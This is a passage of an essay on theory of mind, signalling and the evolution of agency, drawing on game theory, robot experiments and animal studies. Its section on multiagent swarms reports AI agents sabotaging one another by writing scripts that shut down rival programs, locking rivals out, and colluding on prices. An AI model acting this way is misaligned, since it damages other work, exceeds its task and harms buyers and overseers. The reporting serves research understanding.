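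People may also pass for reasons that these models leave out. In a preregistered experiment, Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that the prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game. If some people pass because they hope for a fair split, a researcher who models players as purely selfish may wrongly attribute their passing to optimism.

### How many levels are worth having

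The players in both centipede models reasoned only one to three levels deep, even though deeper reasoning carried no penalty. Saponara and colleagues explain that each level builds on the one below and carries over its mistakes, so a long chain of reasoning becomes unreliable. With enough errors, even one level of reasoning does more harm than good.

The gains from deeper modelling also run out in other simulations. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij used rock-paper-scissors and three other competitive games. Their level-0 players expect an opponent to repeat earlier moves, and each higher level tries to stay one step ahead of the level below. Levels 1 and 2 each clearly beat the level below. Level 3 beat level 2 only narrowly, and when level 3 played level 4, the faster learner usually won.

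De Weerd and colleagues found much the same pattern in a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other. This suggests that the deeper levels' small benefit with three moves was not due to there being only three possible predictions. Modelling was generally less useful in another five-move version, where every move loses to two others, so even a player who knows what her opponent expects cannot tell which of two replies he will choose.

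Competition and coordination can favour different depths of modelling. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, simulated populations of agents at levels 0 to 4. Their level-0 agents track how often an opponent makes each choice, much as Ada counts Ben's mornings. In hide and seek, where the seeker wins by matching the hider's choice and the hider wins by avoiding a match, the shallowest agents died out first and the deepest eventually took over.

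They also used a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Two level-0 agents failed to coordinate, and so did two level-1 agents, like people in a corridor who keep sidestepping the same way. Two level-2 agents succeeded because one decided that its partner was at level 0 and the other decided that its partner was at level 1. Both were wrong, but their mistakes led them to the same choice. Going beyond level 2 brought no further benefit, and evolution ended in a mixture of levels 1 and 2.

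Devaine and colleagues then added agents that learned from reward alone and agents that always played a Nash equilibrium. The reward learners survived only when games were very short, and the Nash players never survived. This supports premise 2 more strongly than the centipede models do, because agents that attribute beliefs displaced both agents that track habits and agents that model nobody. But the result does not apply straightforwardly to people. Devaine and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of human players reason at level 0, and their model would have driven such players to extinction.

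Level 2 reasoning can help more than level 1 when interests are hidden. In *Negotiating with other minds* (2017), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had agents bargain without knowing what the other side wanted. Level 1 helped them little, but level 2 helped a great deal because it let them consider what their own offers would reveal. People also reasoned at level 2 when they bargained with an agent that did. But deeper reasoning is not always better when two agents share a goal. In *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game* (2015), the same researchers found that levels 1 and 2 could help agents set up signals faster, yet in some cases agents cooperated better at lower levels.

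### When the gain covers the cost

In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) proposes a way for an AI system to decide whether to attribute mental states. The decision depends on how complex the situation is, whether the parties have different information, whether the system can calculate a solution without modelling anyone, and how well it reasons. Gurney argues that if the parties all have the same information, there is nothing to apply theory of mind to.

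That last condition is too strict if it refers only to facts about the situation. In Colored Trails, theory of mind helped even though every player could see the board, the chips and everyone's goals. Bidders still could not see how the others would reason from those facts.

Whether a player can calculate a solution depends a good deal on how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum game, a player can calculate a safe mix of moves from the payoffs. When interests coincide and the partner is familiar, a shared habit is enough. A Colored Trails bidder can't rely on either, because he has to offer the responder enough to beat his rival's offer but wants to keep the rest. Modelling the other player can be necessary even without mixed motives, though. In the guessing game, both players want the same thing, but the guesser still has to learn the sender's code because the sender is a stranger.

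These simulations mostly leave out the drawbacks of modelling other agents. Each extra level of modelling can multiply the calculation needed, as in the framework of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. A model can also be wrong, and an agent that trusts it will act on the mistake. Kim, Islam and Goel give an example in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. Their system suggests fellow students a user might like to meet. If a user writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, it may record Seoul as her home and recommend people there until she corrects it.

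Modelling other agents sometimes brings little benefit. Gurney describes a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to build AI coaches for search and rescue teams. The coaches had abilities resembling theory of mind, but these were largely redundant because the teams could do the experimental tasks well without much social interaction. The coaches still made useful contributions.

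Gurney also cites work by de Weerd and colleagues as showing that deeper reasoning is harmful in simple negotiations. In their 2022 simulations, however, bidders who reasoned more deeply on an unchanging board never scored noticeably worse against a given rival. Any harm would have to come from the effort of reasoning, which the scores do not include. On that board, theory of mind gained a bidder 2 points a game against a rival who lacked it, so if the effort were counted as a 3-point deduction, the bidder would have done better to rely on experience. When the board changed every game, theory of mind would have been worth using even with that deduction.

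## Whether reaching goals requires communication

An agent can predict a peer's choices well and still not know something that only the peer has seen. Suppose Ada watches for game from a ridge while Ben waits at a fork below. Each morning the herd is in the east or west valley, with equal probability, and only Ada can see which. Both eat if Ben goes to the herd's valley and go hungry otherwise.

If Ada can't signal, Ben can only guess where to go, so they eat half the time, however well he understands her. If she can shout once for east and twice for west, and he follows her directions, they can eat every day. This is a *signalling game*, usually called a Lewis signalling game after the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote about it in 1969. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the same case with abstract states and finds that the gain from communication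 is exactly 0.5.

### How a shout gets its meaning

The shouts, like the letters in Ni and colleagues' guessing game, have no built-in meaning, so the opposite code would work equally well. Programs that learn such games start without any code. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (2024) explains that their messages gain meaning only through repeated trials, in which sender and receiver both earn a reward when the receiver chooses correctly.

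A simple version needs only bags of tokens. Ada has one bag for each valley, each holding a "one shout" token and a "two shouts" token. Ben has one bag for one shout and another for two, each holding an "east" token and a "west" token. Every morning they each draw a token from the bag that matches what they have just seen or heard, act on it and put it back. After a success, each adds a copy of the token they drew to the same bag.

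Suppose the herd is in the east on the first morning, Ada happens to shout once, and Ben happens to go east. If the herd is in the east again the next morning, their chance of success is 11/18, or 61%. If it is in the west, their chance has fallen to 5/12, or 42%, because one shout now tends to send Ben east. Their average chance has risen only from 50% to 51%. But further successes with the same code make them more likely to use it again, and one shout gradually comes to mean "east".

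Agents may also never start communicating. If Ada shouts at random, Ben does best to ignore her, and while he ignores her, she gains nothing by shouting differently. Game theorists call this a *babbling* equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán points out that it exists in every game where messages are free to send, so two programs can learn to leave a channel unused even when both would gain by using it. Their failure to communicate is therefore only weak evidence that communication would not have helped.

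The game seems to prove premise 3, but only because its rules give Ben no other way to find the herd.

### Cues, trails and rehearsed parts

If Ben could see Ada run down the slope towards the herd, he could follow her and they would eat every day. Her running would be a cue, since she would run the same way if he were not there. They would coordinate using information that only she had, without communicating in the sense used here.

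Agents can also coordinate through traces they leave behind. An ant that has found food lays a scent trail on its way back to the nest. Other ants follow the trail and add their own scent, and the trail fades once the food is gone and they stop renewing it. The ants that lay the trail need never meet those that follow it. *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots endowed with local communication* calls this *stigmergy*, an indirect form of communication in which social insects modify their environment, and contrasts it with the direct exchange of information between robots.

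However, a trace can be useful to others without being communication. Ants lay scent because of its effect on other ants, so the scent is a signal left on the ground. People who cut across a lawn wear a path that guides later walkers just as well, but the path is only a by-product of their walking. Only the worn path is therefore a counterexample to premise 3. The scent trail does show that an animal can communicate without modelling whoever receives the message.

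Coordination can also come from earlier training. In *DM2*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2022) gave each learning agent recordings of one member of an expert team. Each learner tried to reach the same situations as its expert and act the same way, without exchanging messages or sharing components with the other learners. The researchers proved that if the learners take turns improving and every situation keeps some minimum chance of arising, the learners converge on the experts' joint policy. In StarCraft battles, agents that learned from both the recordings and the result of the battle did better than independent agents that learned from the result alone.

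The learners can train separately and act together without communicating, but the recordings they learn from had to come from experts who were already coordinated with one another.

### Why people with different interests say less

Ada has no reason to mislead Ben, because either both eat or both go hungry. Garrido-Merchán sets out Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model, which covers cases where interests only partly overlap. Its messages are *cheap talk*: they have no direct effect on the sender's payoff, do not commit the sender to anything and cannot be checked.

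Suppose a university department needs some share θ of a spare fund, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Only the head of department knows θ, but a manager decides what share to give. The manager wants to give exactly θ, while the head wants θ + *b*, where *b* is the head's *bias*. Each loses the square of the gap between the share given and the share they wanted.

The head can't report θ and expect the manager to believe him. If she believed every report, a head with a bias of 0.1 who needed 0.3 would report 0.4. She would learn to subtract 0.1, and then he would add 0.2.

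Vaguer messages can survive. Say he tells her only "a little" or "a lot", and uses "a little" when θ is below some cutoff *a*. On hearing "a little" she does best to give the middle of that range, *a*/2, and on hearing "a lot" she gives (1 + *a*)/2. A head who needs exactly *a* must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise heads just to one side of the cutoff would switch. The share he wants must therefore lie halfway between her two answers:

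*a* + *b* = *a*/2 + 1/4

which gives

*a* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the manager gives 0.15 if the head reports a need below it and 0.65 if he reports a need above it. A head who needs 0.2 would like 0.3. He tells the truth because it gets him 0.15, which is 0.15 too little, while exaggerating would get him 0.65, which is 0.35 too much. Both gain from this rough exchange. Without it, she would always give 0.5, and the average loss would rise from 0.031 to 0.083 for her and from 0.041 to 0.093 for him.

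As the bias grows, more heads prefer to exaggerate and the cutoff falls. At a bias of 1/4 it reaches zero. Every head then says "a lot", so the manager learns nothing. Finer distinctions fail at a smaller bias. Using *N* different messages requires 2*bN*(*N* − 1) to be less than 1, so three messages need a bias below 1/12. A richer vocabulary would not help, because the limit comes from the difference between the head's and the manager's interests.

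If the bias is 0.3, the manager cannot need cheap talk to do as well as possible, because she could not believe any of it. She gives half the fund whatever the head tells her.

Other kinds of message can work where cheap talk fails. A message may be believable if a liar would lose more by sending it than an honest sender would. A sender may also commit to a way of reporting before learning the facts. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%. But suppose the prosecutor commits to an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result then makes guilt exactly 50% likely, and the judge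 convicts 60% of defendants.

The investigation doesn't benefit the judge, who reaches the right verdict 70% of the time with or without it. Communication can therefore help an agent reach its goal without benefiting the agent that receives it.

### Planning for a team that can't talk

Computer scientists have studied teams whose members all want the same thing. They have measured how much difference communication makes to such a team by how hard it is to find the best plan.

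In the standard model, a planner writes a policy for each agent in advance. The agents act for a fixed number of steps, each seeing only its own observations, and all earn the same reward. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether a plan can reach a given reward is NEXP-complete even for two agents. This means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. No method can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

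Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle might involve a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, several types of tile, and rules about which types may lie next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, as a string of 20 binary digits. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing the other's. They lose a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if the squares are the same and the tiles differ. To be certain of never losing a point, they must agree beforehand on a tiling of the whole floor, which has over a million squares, even though the description of the task is short.

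If the agents could talk, they would only have to tell each other their squares and choose two tiles that fit. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) proves more generally that when messages are free and agents can pass on everything they observe, no plan that relies on silence or lies can do better than sharing it all truthfully. This is because an agent that knows everything can still act as it would have with less information. The team then faces the same problem as a single agent that sees all the observations and controls all the bodies.

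The difficulty depends on what the agents can see. In the table, P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. NP, PSPACE and NEXP are successively larger classes, and their hardest problems are thought to be progressively harder.

| What the agents observe | Without messages | With free, full messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the whole state | P | P |
| Together they see the whole state | NEXP, for three or more agents | P |
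| Together they see part of it | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody sees anything | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference in the first and last rows, because the agents all have the same information without them. This limits premise 3 even for perfect teammates.

The savings also depend on agents being able to send messages without penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) found in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that adding direct or indirect communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. When messages carry a penalty, the planner also has to work out when each one is worth sending.

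These results concern finding the best plan. Two agents who already have a complete tiling in memory can play the tile game perfectly without communicating. If they can communicate, they don't have to prepare for every pair of squares they might have been shown.

### What "communication" means in a proof about equilibrium

The players in a game may not have a planner or a common goal. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, studied how much information such players must exchange to get close to a Nash equilibrium. In games where each of *n* players has two actions, the amount can be at least

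2^(*cn*) bits

where *c* is some positive constant. So each time the number of players grows by a certain fixed amount, the minimum doubles.

"Communication" here means any bits that pass between parties who each start out knowing only their own payoffs, whether or not they send messages, so this result does not prove that agents must send messages. As Roughgarden explains, players who follow uncoupled rules see one another's past moves, and those moves carry information. When a player openly picks the first of two actions, everyone else receives one bit, even if she picked it only for her own benefit. The bound on bits therefore implies a bound on time, and uncoupled players can need exponentially many rounds to get near an equilibrium.

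The bound also applies to players who communicate as openly and honestly as they like. No way of communicating can lead players quickly to an approximate equilibrium in every large game of this kind. The bound is therefore more evidence about the limits of communication than about whether agents need it.

Some related problems require much less communication. In a two-player zero-sum game, players who know the game is zero-sum can each find an equilibrium from their own payoffs without communicating. The number of bits players must exchange to find a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of players. Checking a proposed equilibrium takes very little communication, even when finding one takes a lot.

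### Robots that could light up

Theorems about equilibrium don't show whether agents would start to signal without being taught. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes an early experiment on this question, using evolved colonies of ten simulated robots. Each colony searched for food in an arena three metres square that also contained poison. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only at close range. A robot could turn on a blue light that the others could see. A robot that called others to the food risked being crowded out, because only eight of the ten could feed at once.

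The robots started with random controllers and evolved for 500 generations. Floreano and colleagues disabled the blue lights in the control colonies. The robots in these colonies still evolved to find food and stay by it, and more than half got there within 30 seconds. They didn't need communication to reach their goal, but colonies with working lights did better than the controls in three of four conditions. The conditions varied in whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical and whether selection picked the best colonies or the best individuals.

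When colonies of identical robots competed as colonies, two codes emerged. In 12 of 20 runs, robots lit up near food and moved towards blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near poison and mostly avoided blue light. Colonies using the food code averaged 260 points and those using the poison code 197, yet no colony switched codes in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have broken the code.

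The same dependence makes it hard for signalling to begin. According to *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a signal and the response to it may each be useless or harmful without the other, so selection can easily remove both.

Experiments with unrelated robots competing as individuals suggest one way around this problem. Early on, the robots probably flashed blue light at random. Because they gathered around food, there was more light there, so it served as a cue, and robots that approached it ate more. Floreano and colleagues tested this explanation by forcing robots to flash at random, and the robots did evolve to approach blue light. Once others responded to the light, a robot could gain by shining it far from the food, and the competing robots evolved to do so. Their colonies did worse than colonies without working lights.

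In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) found that competing robots quickly evolved to conceal information about food but never hid it completely. As the light they emitted became less informative, the robots had less to gain by suppressing the information that remained.

### Bargaining without a common language

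In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), pairs of neural networks learned to divide up peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network's input included its own value for each item but not its partner's. They took turns to propose a split, and either could end the bargaining by accepting the other's latest proposal. If neither accepted in time, both got nothing.

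Cao and colleagues varied what the networks could tell each other. With one channel open, each saw the other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. With the other, they exchanged strings of symbols that had no meaning to begin with. When both channels were closed, a network had to accept or refuse a proposal it couldn't see. The scores are the total value the pair obtained, as a share of the most they could have obtained:

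| Reward | Symbols only | Proposals and symbols | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each network's own items | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Both networks' items added together | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish networks gained nothing from the symbols and mostly repeated a single one, but they did benefit from seeing binding proposals. Networks that shared their reward used the symbols to reach almost the best possible split. However, they reached 0.95 even without communication, perhaps because one of them could take everything it valued.

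*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reports that standard learning methods can produce communication between partly competing agents, and that they communicate more the more their interests overlap, as one would expect from Crawford and Sobel's model. Cao and colleagues therefore went too far in taking their own results as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They suspected that their selfish networks failed to communicate partly because the networks kept no memory of earlier games, so neither could punish the other for lying.

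### Swarms with a shared forum

Agents built on language models already have a language when they first interact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when the AI company had copies of its Claude models work together.

In one test, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and they could all post on a shared forum and review one another's findings. Using a model called Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), or about ten flaws per million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

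Communication can't explain all of the swarm's success. The separate agents were told to search each project's core code, but about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Within the core code, the swarm and the separate agents found roughly the same number of flaws per token. The swarm's agents did specialise and build tools for themselves, but the test doesn't separate the effect of communicating from the effect of being free to choose where to look.

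Communication should matter most when each agent holds facts that the others need. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts that each held alone favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of the most capable model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. In theory, a team that communicates freely and fully does as well as one agent that knows everything. These agents could communicate without restriction, but most groups did much worse than the single agent.

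Having a communication channel also didn't stop agents from duplicating effort. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have discussed their work.

In a pricing game, however, agents coordinated without a private channel. Three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still colluded by matching prices to the penny on a public listings board, which rival sellers could read as well as buyers.

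Three agents with incompatible orders had more trouble. Anthropic told each to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began sabotaging each other's work, for example by writing scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. With two older models, most conflicts either ended when one agent locked the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. Agents often made peace by leaving apologies and explanations in shared files, so they communicated even though nobody had given them a forum.

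Communication ended the fighting between agents, which is probably what the users would have wanted, but it didn't get every agent to its goal. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to keep, and the losers gave up their own assignments. An agent that locked out its rivals, by contrast, could finish the job it had been given.

### Signers in Nicaragua

Some deaf people grow up with no language they can perceive because their families don't sign, and they often invent their own gestures, called *homesign*. They provide evidence of how well an agent can pursue goals without language, which language models can't provide because they learn from human writing. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, studied adult homesigners in Nicaragua. These adults held jobs, earned money and had friends, but they did not reliably match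 the number of objects in one set to another when there were more than three.

People can evidently pursue long-term goals without a conventional language. This doesn't show that they could do so without communication, because homesigners gesture to the people around them all the time. Davidson's supporters could also say that such gestures give homesigners the second viewpoint that he thought belief requires.

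Other deaf Nicaraguans share a sign language that developed after new schools in Managua began bringing deaf children together in the late 1970s. Children who arrived later learned it from the first group and made it richer. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) compared adults who had learned the early form as children with adolescents who had learned the later one. They used a picture task that required little language. To pass, a person had to predict what someone with a false belief would do, such as look for an object where they had left it, not knowing it had been moved.

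The adolescents were much better than the adults at predicting what a mistaken person would do. The adults also used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. They had lived among other people for longer and had goals of their own, but this had not been enough for them to pass the test. When Pyers and Senghas tested the signers again about two years later, the adults whose language had developed in the meantime had also got better at these predictions.

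## Whether animal agency arose from dealing with other animals

The Nicaraguan adults had pursued goals for years before they could predict what a mistaken person would do. But their ancestors had lived in groups for millions of years, so their case doesn't show whether group life first gave animals goals. That idea is the origin claim applied to evolution, and it sounds like a well-known theory in biology.

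### The social intelligence hypothesis

The theory is that the demands of living with others drove the evolution of intelligence. Szabo and Ringler (2025), in *Does the Post‐Natal Social Environment Influence Cognitive Development in a Social Gecko?*, trace it to work by Chance and Mead in 1953, Alison Jolly in 1966 and Nicholas Humphrey in 1976. Jolly wrote about lemurs, which are primates known as prosimians, and proposed in her paper's subtitle that the step from prosimian to monkey intelligence "probably took place in a social context". In 1988, Byrne and Whiten wrote of "Machiavellian intelligence", which emphasises outwitting companions. Robin Dunbar's "social brain hypothesis" of 1998 links the size of primates' brains to the size of their groups.

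An animal that lives in a group has many relationships to keep track of. A monkey in a group of ten has nine companions, who form 36 pairs of possible allies or enemies, and in a group of thirty it has 29 companions, who form 406 pairs. It also has to restrain itself. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* gives the example of a low-ranking animal that should not reach for food in front of a dominant one.

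These are good reasons for a social animal to have a bigger brain. But the step Jolly describes begins with prosimians, which already foraged and fled from danger. Evidence that agency arose from dealing with other animals would have to come from much earlier in evolution.

### Tomasello's four stages

The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2022), in *The Evolution of Agency*, starts with early vertebrates and describes four kinds of agency that appeared one after another on the way to humans. emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution* lists the living animals he uses to represent them, and Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains* summarises what each kind added:

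| Kind of agency | Where it first appeared | Living example | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Early vertebrates | Lizards | Setting goals instead of only reacting |
| Intentional | Early mammals | Squirrels | Changing strategy to reach a goal |
| Rational | Early apes | Great apes | Predicting other animals from one's own tendencies |
| Socially normative | Early humans | Humans | Working with others towards a joint goal |

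Tomasello argues that agents evolved because evolution can't prepare an organism for everything that might happen to it. Some organisms therefore evolved to pursue goals, choose what to do in their current situation, and check whether it is working. A hunting lizard, for example, may have to deal with an insect that jumps in an unexpected direction or a twig that snaps under its foot. The same feedback helps with both, although only the insect is an agent.

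Predicting other animals appears at the third stage, after vertebrates had been pursuing goals for hundreds of millions of years. Joint goals come later still. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* contrasts three-year-old children with chimpanzees that hunt monkeys. Several chimpanzees may chase a monkey, but after the kill each grabs as much as it can, and those that didn't hunt may eat as much as those that did. When a task needs two people, the children agree to work together.

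So on Tomasello's account, dealing with others changed agency rather late. Someone who uses "agency" only for the human kind, with its joint goals and shared norms, can say that it arose from dealing with others. But this use is much narrower than Tomasello's own, which is already narrower than the one adopted at the start. He denies agency to the tiny worm *C. elegans* but grants it to lizards, which lack an ape's ability to predict others and a human's ability to share goals.

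His stages are a proposal, and the evidence for them is indirect. Lizards and humans have been evolving for the same length of time since their last common ancestor, so modern lizards are imperfect stand-ins for that ancestor.

### Animals that hide and deceive

In *Thought in a hostile world*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny (2003) sees thought as a response to threats from other animals. Enemies and competitors do physical harm, but they also make the world harder to understand by hiding, deceiving and looking like something else.

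The argument, as Spurrett (2015) explains it in *The Natural History of Desire*, begins with a *detection system*, which links one cue to one response. For example, when hair cells on a cockroach's head register a gust of air, such as the one a striking toad makes, the cockroach runs. Detection systems take few resources to build and run. They work well in a *transparent* environment, where the cues an animal can sense reliably indicate what matters to it.

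But other animals can exploit such a simple link. Some fireflies find mates by approaching the flashes of their own species, and predators lure them by imitating these flashes. Ants attack intruders that lack the right chemical signals, so parasitic beetles copy the signals. The beetles also copy the gestures that make ants hand over food. Sterelny calls an environment *translucent* when its cues are ambiguous, and *hostile* when the ambiguity comes from other living things that benefit from misleading the animal.

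An animal can protect itself by combining cues. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers. To decide whether to throw out an egg, a warbler uses its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. An animal can also respond to the same discovery in several ways. When it notices a predator, it might flee, approach, or stay put and watch. Sterelny argues that these two abilities together produce *decoupled representations*, internal states that track something in the world but don't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. He calls such states "belief-like", at least in humans.

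If Sterelny is right, dealing with other agents helped to produce something like belief, but many of these agents were enemies. A warbler doesn't have to live with a cuckoo, learn from it or help it, so this pressure gives little support to premise 5, which says that the need to model others also brings cooperation.

The argument also does little to explain where goals came from. The cockroach already escapes toads using a single cue, without any of these improvements. Sterelny denies that his account of belief extends to desire. The parts of one body share evolutionary interests and gain nothing by deceiving one another, so thirst can be a reliable sign that the body needs water. If the animal is also frightened, a built-in order of priorities can determine whether it drinks or runs.

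Spurrett thinks Sterelny draws too sharp a contrast between belief and desire. He argues that a body's inner workings can be only so transparent, and that an animal with belief-like states could benefit from tracking how much different outcomes are worth. This would be useful even to an animal living alone, since a berry bush is worth more when the fruit is ripe.

Sterelny does connect belief more closely with social life, conjecturing that truly decoupled representations may have appeared only when great apes began to track one another's minds. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, suspects that such representations are much more widespread. He proposes that a representation is decoupled if it leads to different actions depending on what the animal wants. For example, an animal that recognises a fruit tree might rest in its shade when hot and climb it when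 hungry.

Papineau imagines a rat that has learned to respond to a bell by pressing a lever if it is hungry and pulling a chain if it is thirsty, so the bell alone does not determine what the rat does. He argues that Sterelny, in explaining experiments on rats, assumes that they can learn which action produces which outcome, and is therefore committed to rats having decoupled representations, which are not tied to one kind of response. Rats could then have belief-like states without tracking the minds of others. Papineau adds that this ability may not be common. Frogs use separate visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats, so each kind of information may be tied to one kind of response.

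### Planning an escape

Predators may also have made planning worthwhile. Vertebrates began moving onto land about 380 million years ago, where they could see roughly a hundred times further than in water. An animal that spots a predator from far away has time to plan. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) used a simulation to test when planning would help.

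In their simulation, a prey animal tries to cross a grid to safety while a predator hunts it. One version of the prey plans before each move by imagining what it and the predator might do next. It considers up to 5,000 situations, enough to look about six moves ahead. The other version acts from habit, picking a complete route that has worked before and following it to the end, whatever the predator does.

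Habit worked about as well as planning on open grids, which stood in for open water, and on grids crowded with obstacles. In both, the successful routes were much alike. Planning had a clear advantage on grids with a moderate number of obstacles, which resembled savanna with its open and closed patches. There the planners could hide behind obstacles and use diversions, and the best route depended on where the predator went.

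The planners had to consider the predator's next moves, so this is a case where modelling a peer helps, even when the peer is a predator. But Mugan and MacIver gave the prey an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves, so the result doesn't show how an animal would acquire one. Their version of habit was also very rigid. Prey that could switch to another familiar route when the predator appeared might have done better. Both kinds of prey already had the goal of reaching safety, so the simulation is about why an animal with a goal might start to plan.

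Wooster, Whiting and colleagues, in *Predator-Prey Interactions as Drivers of Cognitive Evolution*, propose that predators and prey have made each other more intelligent through an arms race. They cite evidence that heavy predation increases brain size in guppies, and that prey species that evolved armour or spines tend to have smaller brains, perhaps because they need to outwit predators less. Rivals can pose similar problems. *Napoleonic intelligence* argues that the social intelligence hypothesis should cover encounters with outsiders of the same species as well as life within the group.

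Predation also makes the evidence on group living harder to interpret. Animals may gather in groups for safety, so if social species have larger brains, this could partly be because predation favours both group living and larger brains.

### Group size, diet and habitat

The broadest evidence for the social intelligence hypothesis comes from *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), which combined 584 measured effects from 103 studies of animals in 17 orders. It found support for the hypothesis in comparisons between species, comparisons within species and studies of how animals develop. Support was similar whether researchers had measured brains or tested behaviour. In one within-species example, Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) report in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* that Australian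 magpies in larger groups perform better on cognitive tests.

However, most of this research is on mammals and birds, and even in these groups the pattern doesn't always hold. In a study of more than 140 primate species, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eating species tend to have larger brains than leaf-eating ones. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible reasons: finding fruit takes spatial memory, and fruit supplies more energy. If energy is the main reason, diet explains how primates could fuel large brains but not what they needed them for.

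Reptiles fit the social hypothesis even less well. De Meester and colleagues (2019) found that solitary lizards and snakes have larger brains than social ones. But brain size was not linked to habitat complexity either, so the result gives little support to ecological explanations. Solitary species of African mole-rat also have larger brains and more neurons than social species, although differences in body size make this hard to interpret.

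Basava and colleagues studied octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which have some of the largest brains for their body size of any invertebrates. Most live short and largely solitary lives. The researchers tested a prediction from a mathematical model of brain evolution. In the model, brains use energy but store useful knowledge, which animals can acquire by trial and error or from others. In most versions, animals learn mainly by trial and error, but they can still evolve large brains if what they learn gets them enough calories from their habitat.

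The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a hypothesis to fit the results. They then went through 3,933 papers and collected data on the 79 species for which comparable measurements of adult brains existed. The results below allow for body size and for how closely the species are related. Brain size is on a logarithmic scale, and the unit is one standard deviation:

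| Comparison | Difference in brain size | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor species against open-water species | 0.58 larger | 0.08 to 1.07 larger |
| Gregarious species against solitary species | 0.26 smaller | 0.60 smaller to 0.17 larger |

Species that live in shallower water also tended to have larger brains. Basava and colleagues consider shallow water and the seafloor richer in food and more varied than the deep sea and open water. Octopuses are mostly solitary, so they could have accounted for the result on sociality, but the estimate for the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish alone was almost the same.

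These animals show that large brains can evolve without much of a social life, but they are a weaker test of whether social life can also produce large brains. A squid counts as gregarious if it usually swims in a school, and researchers know little about how schools work, so schools may involve nothing like the alliances and rivalries of monkeys. The model also predicted a weak, absent or negative link with sociality, so only a clearly positive link would have counted against it. The link with habitat could also run the other way, with larger brains allowing some species to live on the seafloor.

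A model of human evolution gives social life a larger role, though still a smaller one than the environment. González-Forero and Gardner (2018) calculated how large people's brains and bodies should grow, given the energy a brain uses and the problems it helps solve. Their results best matched real humans when 60% of the problems were ecological, such as finding food alone, 30% were solved by cooperating, and 10% involved competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant, which fits poorly with the Machiavellian version of the social hypothesis. But the model starts from ancestors that were already apes, so it doesn't address how agency began.

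### What brain size can show

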